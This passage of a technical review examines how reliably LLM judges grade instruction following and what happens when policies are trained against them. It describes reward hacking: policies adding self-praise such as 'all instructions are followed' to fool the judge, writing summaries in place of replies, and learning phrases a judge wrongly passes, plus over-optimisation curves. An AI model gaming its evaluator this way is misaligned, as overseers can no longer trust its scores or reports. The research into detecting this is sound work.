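Every model tested both ways did worse when it compared whole responses without the list. Reward models did even worse, and the best reached a tau of only 0.133.

Judges did relatively well on constraints about numbers and formats, and badly on style and "situation" constraints, which depend on the social context. The gap between judges and people was also widest on these two types, which include constraints like "warm but firm". Judges also did worse when an instruction had many constraints, when the conversation had four or more turns, and when the responses came from stronger models. This last effect complicates training, because a policy's responses become harder to judge as it improves.

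Judges sometimes systematically prefer the wrong response. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a dataset in which the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request. Suppose the shop's system prompt forbids promising a delivery date and a customer asks for one. The system prompt has priority, but many judges prefer the reply that gives the customer a date. When judges compared whole responses on this subset, GLM-4.6 had a tau of −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a tau of −0.474, both far worse than guessing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini were only slightly above zero, at 0.161 and 0.211.

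### Criteria on which judges disagree

*RubricEval* tests judges on 3,486 verdicts, each on a single criterion. It divides them into an easy set of 2,034 and a hard set of 1,452. Four judges that took both halves did much worse on the hard one:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy | Balanced accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
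| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, did little better than chance on the hard set. The judge for AdvancedIF, o3-mini, scored 70.2%.

The value of these figures depends on where the labels came from. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) first graded whole rubrics, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy set with their shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments on each side. If those two agreed, the case went into the hard set. Otherwise, the researchers dropped it.

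Both sets therefore consist of cases that good judges had already disagreed on, so neither score estimates how often GPT-4o errs on an ordinary criterion. The selection also biases the hard test against the four models used to make it, because on each hard case at least one of them had to be wrong. Two of the four, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were later scored on the hard test and got 63.1% and 55.7%.

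The selection helped o3, which came first on the hard set with 84.8%. A hard case has a label only if o3 agreed with that label, so o3's score largely measures whether it gives the same answer again without seeing the other models' arguments. The 83.0% scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which played no part in the labelling, is probably more informative.

People checked 160 of the labels, drawn from both sets, and agreed with 85% of them, for a kappa of 0.70. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 91%. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85% against these labels, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. Label errors are a less plausible explanation for GPT-4o's low score, because if 15% of the hard labels were wrong at random, its measured accuracy of 56% would correspond to a true accuracy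 of about 59%.

The two benchmarks conflict on tone. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of criteria about style and tone but 66.8% of those about format, the opposite of the pattern in IF-RewardBench. One possible reason is that *RubricEval* dropped cases on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed, which may have removed the most doubtful questions about tone. IF-RewardBench used human labels for such questions, so its finding that style is hard to judge deserves more weight.

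### Why judges go easy when they grade many rules at once

He and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both gave the judge the whole rubric in one call, which takes less compute than a separate call for each rule. But a judge may reach a different verdict on a rule when the prompt includes other rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* with six judges, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

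In one example from Liao and colleagues, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply as breaking the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violations when given the full set of rules.

Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be warm", but judges were also more lenient on rules about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and preventing imminent harm. Judges could likewise apply a firm rule such as "no promised date" more leniently when it is part of a long rubric.

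Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the whole set of rules conflicts with its separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of that rise probably comes from the measure. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of separate checks, and the checks were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations with 57 rules. If it made no such mistake when grading the whole set, it would count as inconsistent without being too lenient. The lower violation rates for individual rules are better evidence of leniency, because they don't depend on how many rules the judge checks.

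The reasons for the leniency aren't settled. When the prompt only asked whether any rule had been broken, some judges skipped rules. Gemma-4-31B usually checked the most suspicious ones, while Olmo-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes focused on one rule and didn't check the rest. But skipping can't fully explain the leniency, because requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer. In those runs, the judges' overall verdicts almost always matched their verdicts on the individual rules, so the leniency came from how they read each rule, not from how they combined the verdicts. A judge can interpret one rule in light of the others and find a reason to excuse a violation. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules more clearly both helped, which suggests that both the judge and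 the wording contribute to the problem.

None of this shows which verdict was right. A judge that sees "Be warm" on its own may apply it too strictly to a reply about a spreadsheet. *RubricEval* provides some evidence for separate grading. With reasoning, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it graded one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it graded the whole rubric. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of separate grading, because the easy set's labels also came from single-criterion grading, and GPT-4.1 was one of the graders. On the hard set, separate grading helped by only four or five points.

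The grading method can also change a benchmark score substantially. Three judges graded the same Qwen2.5-7B responses on CFBench. When they graded the whole rubric at once without reasoning, the share of criteria they marked as met ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). When they graded one criterion per call with reasoning, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 25 points to 12.

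Grading each criterion separately takes more judge calls. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for writing rubrics automatically, has the judge check one criterion per call and repeats each check three times. With 16 responses to a prompt and eight criteria, that takes 384 calls, compared with 16 if the judge grades each response in a single call.

### Length, position and self-preference

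A judge can favour a response because of its length or position, or because the judge's own model wrote it (self-preference). These biases mostly concern comparisons between responses. A judge that checks one response at a time can't favour the one it reads first, but length or a familiar style can still influence it.

The design of IF-RewardBench limits how much biases about length, position and self-preference could affect its results. The better response is the longer one in 49.35% of pairs, so a judge that chose by length would be right about half the time. Wen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the responses, which turns a preference for one position into random error. One model wrote all the responses to each instruction, so a judge couldn't favor its own model's response over a competitor's. Such favoritism could add errors when a judge compares a policy with a rival model.

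The same researchers also ran judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, an older test. Each item pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't but may look better. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response 88.7% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 61.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B 43.9%. The last result is worse than chance, so a polished style can evidently mislead a small judge more often than not.

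Even a judge given explicit criteria may base its overall choice on something else. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined four judges that used a rubric of five criteria on Arena-Hard. On average, the judges' ratings on those criteria left about 55% of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained. Some of that may be random noise, and some may come from preferences that the rubric doesn't mention.

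### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong, for example if it always passes defensive replies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small open models scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, with each model scoring every response three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. Qwen2.5 7B gave identical scores for 92.3% of responses and had a correlation of 0.340.

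The human scorers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the result. Both models gave scores that were too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by nearly 10. These are weak judges by current standards, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very small model. The study shows that a judge can have one of the two qualities without the other, but it doesn't show how often this happens with a strong judge.

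Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, tested stronger judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 653 constraints that people had labelled "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree," has two sentences but uses the letter. The researchers had the judges grade the same responses five times, and also reworded the prompts and responses without changing the correct labels. More accurate judges weren't always more stable, and letting judges reason improved their accuracy without reliably making them more stable. Judges that did well overall could also be less reliable on the rarer "partial" and "no" cases, which would be easy to miss in an overall score because 85% of the labels are "yes".

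Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors. In IF-RewardBench, five votes raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.484, but nine votes did no better. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes most of the time. If a judge has a 30% chance of wrongly passing a particular defensive reply, taking the majority of five independent votes lowers that chance to 16%. But if the chance starts at 70%, voting raises it to 84%.

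### Long agent logs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools to search the web or edit files. To decide whether an agent followed an instruction, a judge may have to read a long record of what the agent did. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 criteria. The research reports in their set average about 7,100 tokens and the coding logs about 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every case. The groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest from the evidence.

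The best judge models came close to human accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for people, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on coding logs, compared with 90.5%. These figures are much more encouraging than those from IF-RewardBench, but Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify. It is easier to check whether a response includes a required citation than whether it sounds defensive, so these results are weak evidence of how well models judge tone.

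The judges were more likely to make some errors on longer texts. In the coding logs, the evidence for one criterion may be spread over dozens of tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Every judge tested lost accuracy on these logs, often ten points or more, when it graded four or five criteria per call. Grading several criteria together made little difference on the shorter research reports.

Even in a short exchange, a judge can miss a violation when the response also does something right. In one example, a hidden system prompt told the agent never to reveal secret keys or mention the rule itself. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule as its reason. The judge passed the response on the criterion about not disclosing the system prompt because the agent hadn't revealed the key, which was a separate requirement. More generally, judges often accepted partial evidence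 as enough or added demands that weren't in the criterion.

The wording of the grading prompt also affects a judge's accuracy. On a sample of the coding logs, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure accuracy again.

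The strongest judges made partly different mistakes. The average overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. These figures are consistent with the earlier finding that leading models tend to err on the same items, if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made. By that measure, two judges that each erred independently on 8% of cases would have an overlap of only about 4%. A second judge would catch many errors here, but fewer than if the judges' errors were independent.

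### How errors add up

A judge can be right about most individual criteria and still often get at least one wrong when a response has several. If it is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, then for a response with eight criteria, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Accuracy per criterion | All 5 right | All 8 right | All 10 right |
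|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 35% |
| 85% | 44% | 27% | 20% |

A judge's errors are rarely independent, since a confusing response may cause several at once. If a judge is 95% accurate on each of eight criteria, the share of responses it grades entirely correctly could range from 60%, if it never makes more than one error per response, to 95%, if all its errors fall on the same responses.

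The kind of error matters as well. Suppose the judge that passes 95% of followed constraints and catches about 60% of violations makes its errors independently. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a reply that meets all eight criteria would receive the reward 66% of the time. A reply that breaks one would receive it 28% of the time, because the judge has a 40% chance of missing the violation and a 70% chance of passing the other seven criteria. The reward therefore favours the better reply on average, but about a third of the replies that meet every criterion would receive no reward.

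With an equally weighted sum, the true gap between these two replies is one-eighth, or 0.125. The judge's average scores for them would be 0.95 and 0.88, a gap of only 0.07, because its missed violations and false alarms remove almost half of the difference. The random error in a single score would typically be about 0.08, so in any one comparison the reply with the violation could easily score higher. Over many prompts, a model can still learn from scores this noisy, provided that the errors don't keep favouring the same kind of reply.

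### Why test accuracy need not predict usefulness in training

A judge that scores better on a fixed test should choose somewhat better responses. Wen and colleagues checked this by having judges pick the best of eight human-graded responses to each of 300 new instructions. When the judges used lists of constraints, Gemini 3 Flash chose responses that met 85.1% of the constraints on average, and Qwen 2.5 7B chose responses that met 80.7%. Their taus on IF-RewardBench were 0.572 and 0.094, so a very large difference in ranking ability raised the share of constraints met by 4.4 points. QwQ-32B had a lower tau than DeepSeek-V3.2 but chose slightly better responses. IF-RewardBench still predicted these results better than the older tests in the comparison.

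Picking from eight finished responses is also easier than supplying a reward for training, because the responses don't change in reaction to the judge's choices. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some affect training more than others. If a judge scores every response in a group too high by the same amount, its accuracy falls, but the error cancels out in GRPO. A rare mistake can do far more damage if the policy learns to trigger it consistently.

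Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time about whether a reply is defensive, and its errors are random. Another is right 97% of the time but passes any reply that opens with "I completely understand your frustration", even if the rest is defensive. The second judge scores higher on a test set where few replies open that way. But during training, the policy can learn to open every reply with that sentence, which makes the judge's errors more common.

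## What gains have been reported from training against a judge?

Training against an imperfect judge can still improve a policy if most of the judge's verdicts are right. Three studies from 2025 trained policies against judges to improve instruction following, and all three report gains. They differ in where they got the criteria, how they turned verdicts into a reward, and what they used to grade the trained policy. The last difference matters most for telling real gains from reward hacking.

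### Choosing between finished responses with a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), although the algorithm is direct preference optimization on fixed pairs. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the criteria and judged the responses.

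The larger model wrote each checklist by reading several responses of varying quality and listing the ways a response could fail. The researchers also had it extract the requirements from the instruction alone. A policy trained on those simpler checklists scored 72.8% on FollowBench, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained on the main checklists.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The shop owner, for example, might have received a description of a warm but firm reply instead of a reply to send to the customer. The researchers suspected reward hacking, so they added one criterion, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to suit the context.

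The policy generated two responses to each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained the policy to prefer the response with the higher total score. They also trained policies on the same instructions with other sources of feedback. The table gives the scores in percent. The IFEval and FollowBench scores are the share of responses that meet every constraint, and the last two columns are win rates against a baseline model.

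| Training | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge with checklists (RLCF) | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklists | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
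| Imitating the 72B model | 64.1 | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |

Only RLCF raised every score. In the third row, the same judge gave each response an overall score from 0 to 100 without a checklist, and the resulting policy did worse than the untrained one in every column. The checklists therefore made the judge's reward helpful rather than harmful. They matter less for the six-point gain on InFoBench, since ArmoRM produced nearly the same gain without them.

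IFEval is the only one of the five benchmarks that needs no judge, and its results are weak. The strict score rose by 0.1 points, less than one prompt out of 541. The loose score rose by 2.3 points, so more of the trained policy's passes depended on removing asterisks or an opening or closing line. The researchers report moderate variance in their IFEval results.

The evidence for RLCF therefore comes mostly from judged benchmarks. The main text doesn't name the judges, but these benchmarks normally use versions of GPT-4, which come from a different developer than the Qwen training judge. On FollowBench, the largest gain was on content constraints (60.0% to 66.4%). Scores on style constraints rose from 87.3% to 90.7%, and scores on "situation" constraints rose from 78.1% to 80.0%. Those two types are closer to the shop owner's request for a warm but firm tone, so the benefit for that request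 may be smaller than the headline figures.

### Leaving the counting to programs

*VerIF* used online reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores the policy's outputs during training. The two starting models were a version of Tülu 3 that had received only supervised tuning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B read existing responses and write constraints that those responses already met, which avoids impossible requests. Scripts set the length limits. This produced 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's developer, judged the constraints on format, content or style, which made up about 78% of the total, and programs checked the rest.

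The programs give a response 1 if it meets all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise, and the judge does the same for the remaining constraints. The reward is the average of the two scores. All four of the shop owner's replies meet the word limit and have three bullet points, so the programs would give each of them 1. The judge would give 1 only to reply A, so reply A would receive a reward of 1 and the other three would receive 0.5. GRPO then trains the policy on groups of 16 responses.

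The researchers retrained the Tülu model with parts of the reward removed to find out what each part contributed. IFEval and CFBench, the Chinese benchmark with rubrics, count responses that meet every constraint. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several turns and languages, and the table gives the third-turn score.

| Reward | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 32% |
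| Programs and judge | 84.5% | 54.0% | 42% |
| Judge checks every constraint | 81.7% | 51.2% | 41% |
| Judge only, program-checked constraints ignored | 76.2% | 52.0% | 39% |
| Programs only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 32% |

These figures come from the November 2025 conference version of *VerIF*, which corrects the preprint's CFBench score of 72% with both parts. With the correction, removing the programs lowers that score by three points instead of raising it by one. Training with programs alone left the CFBench score unchanged, so the gain came from the judge.

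The Tülu model also made large gains on other judged benchmarks. Its score rose from 33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench, which tests system prompts, and from 62.0% to 68.6% on FollowBench, here measured as the share of constraints met. GPT-4o graded the judged benchmarks. It comes from a different developer than the training judge, but it did little better than chance on the hard criteria in *RubricEval*.

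Some of the improvement reflects a low starting point. The finished version of Tülu 3, which had been through its developers' own preference training and reinforcement learning, scored 70.3% on FollowBench and 43% on CFBench. Training against the judge brought the unfinished model to about the same scores, but no higher. Its IFEval score did exceed the finished version's. That score is slightly inflated because the researchers used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint, but this can't plausibly explain a gain of 16 points.

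The gain on FollowBench depended on the quality of the judge. With an untuned 7B reasoning model as judge and the same programs, the IFEval score still rose to 77.1%, but the FollowBench score stayed at 62.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the 7B model on about 130,000 verdicts from QwQ-32B. With the tuned judge, the policy reached 68.8% on FollowBench, about the same as with QwQ-32B as judge.

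### Training the judge on human verdicts

For their method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), He and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as the starting policy and fine-tuned separate versions of it to write rubrics and to judge responses. People wrote the training prompts. They trained the rubric writer on several thousand expert-written rubrics, and on new prompts its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.790, up from 0.639 before tuning.

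The judge was trained in two stages. In the first, annotators evaluated responses on each criterion, recording a yes or no and a reason, and supervised tuning on about 5,000 prompts taught the model to reproduce these evaluations. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. The judge wrote its own justification and verdict for each criterion, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the human ones, which an automatic verifier can calculate.

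The researchers measured the judge's agreement with people on responses held out from training:

| Judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untuned | 0.515 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

The researchers don't report how well two annotators agreed with each other, which makes it hard to tell how much room for improvement remained.

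With the tuned judge and the all-or-nothing reward, the policy's average on AdvancedIF rose 6.7 points, from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest increase was on system prompts (42.4% to 51.5%). On MultiChallenge, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, or about eight prompts out of 273, which could easily be chance. On IFEval, the score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%. The policy was already near the top of that benchmark, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence about whether training worked.

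The judge for AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge was o3-mini. By the researchers' own measure, it agreed with people no better than the training judge did, and both judges used the same grading prompt. The 6.7-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but some of it could still come from replies that only look compliant.

The comparison of reward designs by He and colleagues is less reliable than it appears. They report an average of 58.1% for the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% for the fractional reward and 55.7% for a mixture, but the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8%. With the fractional reward, the policy scored 64.4% on multi-turn conversations but 49.8% on single messages, 11 points lower than before training. Those two scores would look more ordinary if they were swapped. The results favour the all-or-nothing reward, but someone should repeat the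 runs before relying on the size of the difference.

### When the policy praises its own answer

Early in the RIFL experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving higher rewards. In the shop owner's case, a reply could promise delivery before the weekend and end by stating that it makes no promises.

He and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the judge and adding two criteria to every rubric. The first is that the response must be clean, without "weird artifacts" such as very verbose self-evaluation. The second is that it must be complete, with no last sentence cut off. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward, so self-praise doesn't help the policy when the judge notices it.

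The researchers say these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison, illustrated by one prompt in which a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes and stops. The policy trained without them adds a note to most of the jokes about which requirements it meets, assures the teacher that everything is in order, and then reprints the whole list several times.

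In a second example, the prompt asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the untuned judge writes the invitation, counts its exclamation marks and rewrites the text again and again. The policy trained against the tuned judge writes a single clean invitation.

The clean responses are much more pleasant to read without the self-praise, but they still break instructions. The invitation from the policy trained with the tuned judge contains ten exclamation marks, twice the limit. The teacher wanted about half of the jokes to mention fruit or vegetables, but all five jokes in the clean response do. Two chosen examples can't show how often self-praise or broken instructions occur.

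To confirm the claim, the researchers would need to train policies that differ only in the two added criteria, with several runs of each, and count how often self-evaluation appears in a random sample of responses. They would also need the same count for the untrained policy, and the people counting should not know which policy wrote each response. Repeating the count at several checkpoints would show whether the behaviour returns later in training.

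The readers would also have to look for subtler substitutes, such as a reply that opens with "Here is a warm but firm response." This is a claim about the reply itself, but a judge may not consider it a weird artifact. Another useful test would be to delete all such remarks and grade the responses again. If the scores fell, the remarks were still influencing the judge. These checks would require more grading but no new methods.

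### Smaller trials and human comparisons

*Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for grading with rubrics, includes a small training run on AdvancedIF's single-message prompts. The run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards from Gemini 3 Flash and cost about $12 in total. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The number of responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average response became a third shorter. The shorter responses are mildly reassuring, because a policy that exploits a judge's bias toward length would write longer ones.

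The researchers then generated new responses from the policy before and after training and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The result was in the same direction, but they call it inconclusive. Both the judge and the responses had changed, so the test couldn't isolate the judge's effect. On IFEval, eight of nine instruction types held steady or improved. A gain of nine responses out of 81 is also small enough that it could plausibly be due to chance.

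In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained one Qwen3-1.7B policy against a reward model that outputs only a number, and another against a Qwen3-32B judge they had trained themselves, which reasons in text before scoring. The policy trained against the reasoning judge scored higher on AlpacaEval (49.2% versus 47.2%) and on the hard prompts in a newer version of Arena-Hard (8.4% versus 6.0%). This suggests that a reasoning judge is better for training. Both benchmarks compare whole responses, though, so the differences may have little to do with whether the policy followed particular instructions.

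Evidence from human raters comes mainly from related tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blinded comparison between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and its starting model. The majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy's response in 50.7% of pairs and the starting model's in 8.7%, with no clear preference in the rest. The majority of four judge models preferred the trained policy's response in 63.3% of pairs and the starting model's in 13.3%. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 85% of the time with people and 83% with the judges. People and judges mostly agreed on the direction, but people were less likely to see a difference. The annotators weren't experts, and the researchers describe the comparison as a small diagnostic check.

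In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by a trained Qwen3-4B policy and one by the untrained version. They preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, against about 25% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that rubric-based training can produce writing that people prefer, but only partial evidence that it improves instruction following, because a reader can prefer a story that ignores its brief.

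### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table sorts the main results by what graded them. The gains are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Result | Gain | Grader | Relation to the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCF, IFEval | 0.1 strict, 2.3 loose | Program | None |
| *VerIF*, IFEval (Tülu) | 16.1 strict | Program | None, but programs also supplied part of the reward |
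| RIFL, IFEval | 0.1 | Program | None |
| *Autorubric*, perfect scores | From 21 to 30 of 81 | Gemini 3 Flash | Same model |
| RIFL, AdvancedIF | 6.7 | o3-mini | Different developer, same grading prompt |
| RLCF, InFoBench and FollowBench | 6.0 and 3.9 | Judge, normally a version of GPT-4 | Different developer if the usual judge |
| *VerIF*, CFBench (Tülu) | 10 | GPT-4o | Different developer |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | 50.7% wins, 8.7% losses | People, not experts | None |
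| *Rubric Curriculum RL*, stories | 70.5% wins | People, professionals | None |

Gains measured by programs are the hardest to dispute, because a word counter will fail an overlong reply however persuasive it is. They show that the policy meets more constraints of the kind tested, but not that its tone has improved. The one large gain in this group also came from training with programs that checked similar constraints.

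When the training judge also grades the results, as in *Autorubric*, a gain shows that training ran properly but can't rule out reward hacking. A newer or larger judge from the same family is a somewhat better test because it may catch some of the first judge's mistakes. None of the main results here depends on such a judge.

Grading by an unrelated judge rules out exploits that work only on the training judge. All three 2025 studies appear to grade their main results this way, which makes those results better evidence than a rising reward. But judges share many of their errors, so a policy that learned to sound less defensive without being less defensive might still get high scores from both judges.

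People can settle that question by checking each criterion separately without knowing which policy wrote the reply. The two human comparisons in the table asked mainly which response was better, so they establish a preference. He and colleagues collected human verdicts on individual criteria to train and test their judge, but didn't ask people to grade the trained policy in the same way. *VerIF* doesn't include such grading either. A few hundred such verdicts would be better evidence about the 6.7-point gain than another judged benchmark.

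Control runs test whether the judge's verdicts caused the gain. In a random-reward run, the policy trains on the same prompts, but its rewards are unrelated to its responses, so any gain must come from the rest of the procedure. The equivalent for preference optimization is to choose the preferred response in each pair at random. None of the three 2025 studies reports such a run. The weak-judge run in *VerIF* is a partial substitute, because it left the FollowBench score unchanged and so shows that training doesn't raise that score automatically.

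Supervised tuning on the same prompts tests whether a simpler method would have done as well. Only the RLCF study included this comparison, and the result depended on the starting model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised tuning on the 72B model's responses lowered most scores, while RLCF raised them. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that supervised tuning on WildChat raised the FollowBench score from 38.8% to 55.8%, while RLCF raised it only to 51.7%. For a model that starts with low scores, a large gain from training against a judge may therefore be no more than supervised tuning would have achieved.

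## How does training exploit a judge's mistakes?

Training against a judge can teach a policy both to follow instructions and to trigger the judge's mistakes, because both raise the reward. For example, the judge described earlier passes any reply that opens with "I completely understand your frustration". Suppose a group contains 16 replies to the shop's customer, all defensive and otherwise equally good, and only one opens with that sentence. The judge wrongly passes that reply, which gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of the others gets −0.26. Training therefore makes the opening more common.

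When half the replies in a group have the opening, their advantage is +1 and the other replies' is −1, so training still favours the opening. Once all 16 have it, training neither favours nor discourages it.

This can happen even if the policy has no information about the judge. The policy only has to write the sentence occasionally, and the judge has to make the same mistake each time.

A policy can improve for hundreds of steps before the judge's mistakes outweigh the real gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage when increasing the training reward strictly decreases the true reward.

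### A score that rises, peaks and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first quantitative account of over-optimisation with learned reward models. Human ratings of every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on 90% of those comparisons, and then used the smaller models to train policies.

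As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. If d is the square root of that divergence, the change in the large model's score during reinforcement learning is approximately:

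R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β how quickly the gains turn into losses. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. If the peak is at a distance of 5, the policy has lost its whole gain by a distance of 13.6. The formula is a fit to data, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails very close to the starting point.

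They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n responses and the policy itself doesn't change. The score again rises and then falls, along the slightly different curve d(α − βd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so over-optimisation did less damage. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

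GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy may not prevent the policy from exploiting the judge's mistakes. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used an older algorithm, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

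Random noise in the reward can't explain why the true score falls. Suppose the training score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of any rise in the training score that is real is then:

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the rise is real. Noise of this kind makes gains smaller than they look, but it doesn't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training that moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, because that was true of its training data. The rule then fails when the policy starts to write answers far longer than any in that data.

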